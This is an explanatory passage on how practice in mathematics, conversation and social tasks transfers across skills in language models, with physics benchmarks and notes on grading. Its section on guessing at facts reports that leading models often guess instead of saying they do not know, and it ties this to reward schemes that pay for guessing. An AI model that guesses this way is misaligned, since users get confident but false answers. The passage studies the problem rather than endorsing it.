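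The order of training can reverse the effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model that practised only science scored 38.3% on the science test. After further practice on mathematics, it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. A model that practised mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. Developers can avoid some of this loss by mixing subjects. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined six subjects, the model generally did about as well in each as a model that had practised only that one.

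### Practising conversation

Yin and colleagues also compared training on mathematics with training on ordinary conversation. They trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 competition problems, using a program to check the answers, and another on 5,000 open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the replies.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
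|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The copy trained on conversation was never shown a correct answer to a mathematics problem, yet it did almost as well on MATH-500 as the copy trained on mathematics. Mathematics training had a clear advantage only on the AIME. It also improved conversation a great deal, but far less than conversation training did. An 8-billion-parameter model gave much the same results. Yin and colleagues found that the gains in mathematics came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors rather than from tidier answers.

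Practice on social tasks can also improve mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports that models got better at mathematics and at following instructions after practising in simulated groups of agents. Skill in one social task can carry over to a similar one, but it doesn't always help with others. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), practice at haggling over classified adverts raised a model's score in a similar marketplace game from 0.17 to 0.49. A model that practised the marketplace game itself scored 0.84, but on average did no better on five other social tasks.

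These experiments support a weaker claim than Bubeck's. Practising almost any kind of reasoning seems to bring out general habits that a model picked up in pretraining, and mathematics is an easy way to do this but not a uniquely good one. However, none of the experiments tests the ability he cares about most. They used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, on questions that take minutes rather than days. Finding errors in a week-long proof may teach a model something that short exercises don't.

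### Calculations in physics

Theoretical physics is the best place to look for a similar level of skill outside mathematics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems whose answers were easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

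| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost less than $3 each on average. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. Weaker models made errors that a specialist would have noticed. In one problem about black holes, Gemini and GLM took formulas from a paper on five-dimensional space and used them unchanged in four dimensions.

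This result counts against Frank's claim that success in mathematics has limited implications for the rest of science, at least for theoretical physics. It doesn't count against the view that checking is what matters, because Chandra and colleagues chose only problems with checkable answers. Most of the problems involve applying a known technique to a new case. The researchers add that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

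They think this is because calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen an interesting question, turned it into something calculable, and found a simpler version if it proved too hard. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction in this way and often propose problems about details that people find dull. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

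A model can also reach the correct number through a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to rederive and extend published results in physics, therefore requires more than a matching number. The remaining failures include missing arguments, errors in the structure of a theory, and algebra mistakes. Automatic grading can also underrate models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts regraded the leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models scoring close to the maximum.

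### Progress on tasks that are hard to check

Most measures of progress leave out tasks without a clear answer, so it is harder to say how fast models have improved at them. On the three Epoch AI measures where progress sped up, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, but its tasks are also scored automatically, so it doesn't show how fast models improve at tasks without a clear answer. Its steady pace is evidence that progress can be uneven even where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI could also have missed a change in pace, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

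### Guessing at facts

Leading models still sometimes guess at factual questions instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a question set called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

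The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it covers only the questions a model doesn't know, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about 12 wrong answers, about the same number as a model that knows only 40 and guesses on 20% of the rest.

Facts are easy to check, so a lack of checking can't explain this weakness. The way training rewards answers might explain it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether this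 is the main cause, but Gemini's low rates show that a high rate is avoidable.

### Are some ordinary language tasks now harder than mathematics?

For the strongest models, some tasks outside mathematics are harder than mathematics. Mint notes that people once expected mathematics to be one of the last fields that AI would transform. In 2021, a model could write a passable paragraph but not solve a competition problem. Now GPT-6 Astra can do nearly every calculation that 50 physics problems require, while a later model in the same series often makes up an answer to a factual question instead of saying that it doesn't know.

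The percentages can't establish a new ranking, because the difficulty of a test depends on who wrote it. Any model would fail a quiz on obscure enough facts or a set of unsolved conjectures. The kind of failure behind a low score is more informative.

An invented fact is an error, but a low score for conversation may reflect the choice of judge. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the judge was another language model, which chose the better of two replies. When they replaced an older Qwen model with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval score of the copy that had practised conversation fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, although its replies were the same. Both judges still ranked it above the copy that had practised mathematics.

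Human experts can also disagree, which limits the score any model could get. Suppose editors compare pairs of essays, and two editors choose the same essay 65% of the time. A model that agrees with an editor 62% of the time judges essays about as well as another editor would. If the editors agreed with each other 95% of the time, a model with the same 62% score would be much worse than an editor. Interpreting the model's score therefore requires knowing how often the editors agree with each other.

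Choosing a research problem falls somewhere in between. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists share an understanding of what makes a problem interesting, though it is "far from a consensus". Mathematics has the same difficulty. Frank quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians still have to argue about whether a theorem was worth proving, even when Lean can check its proof.
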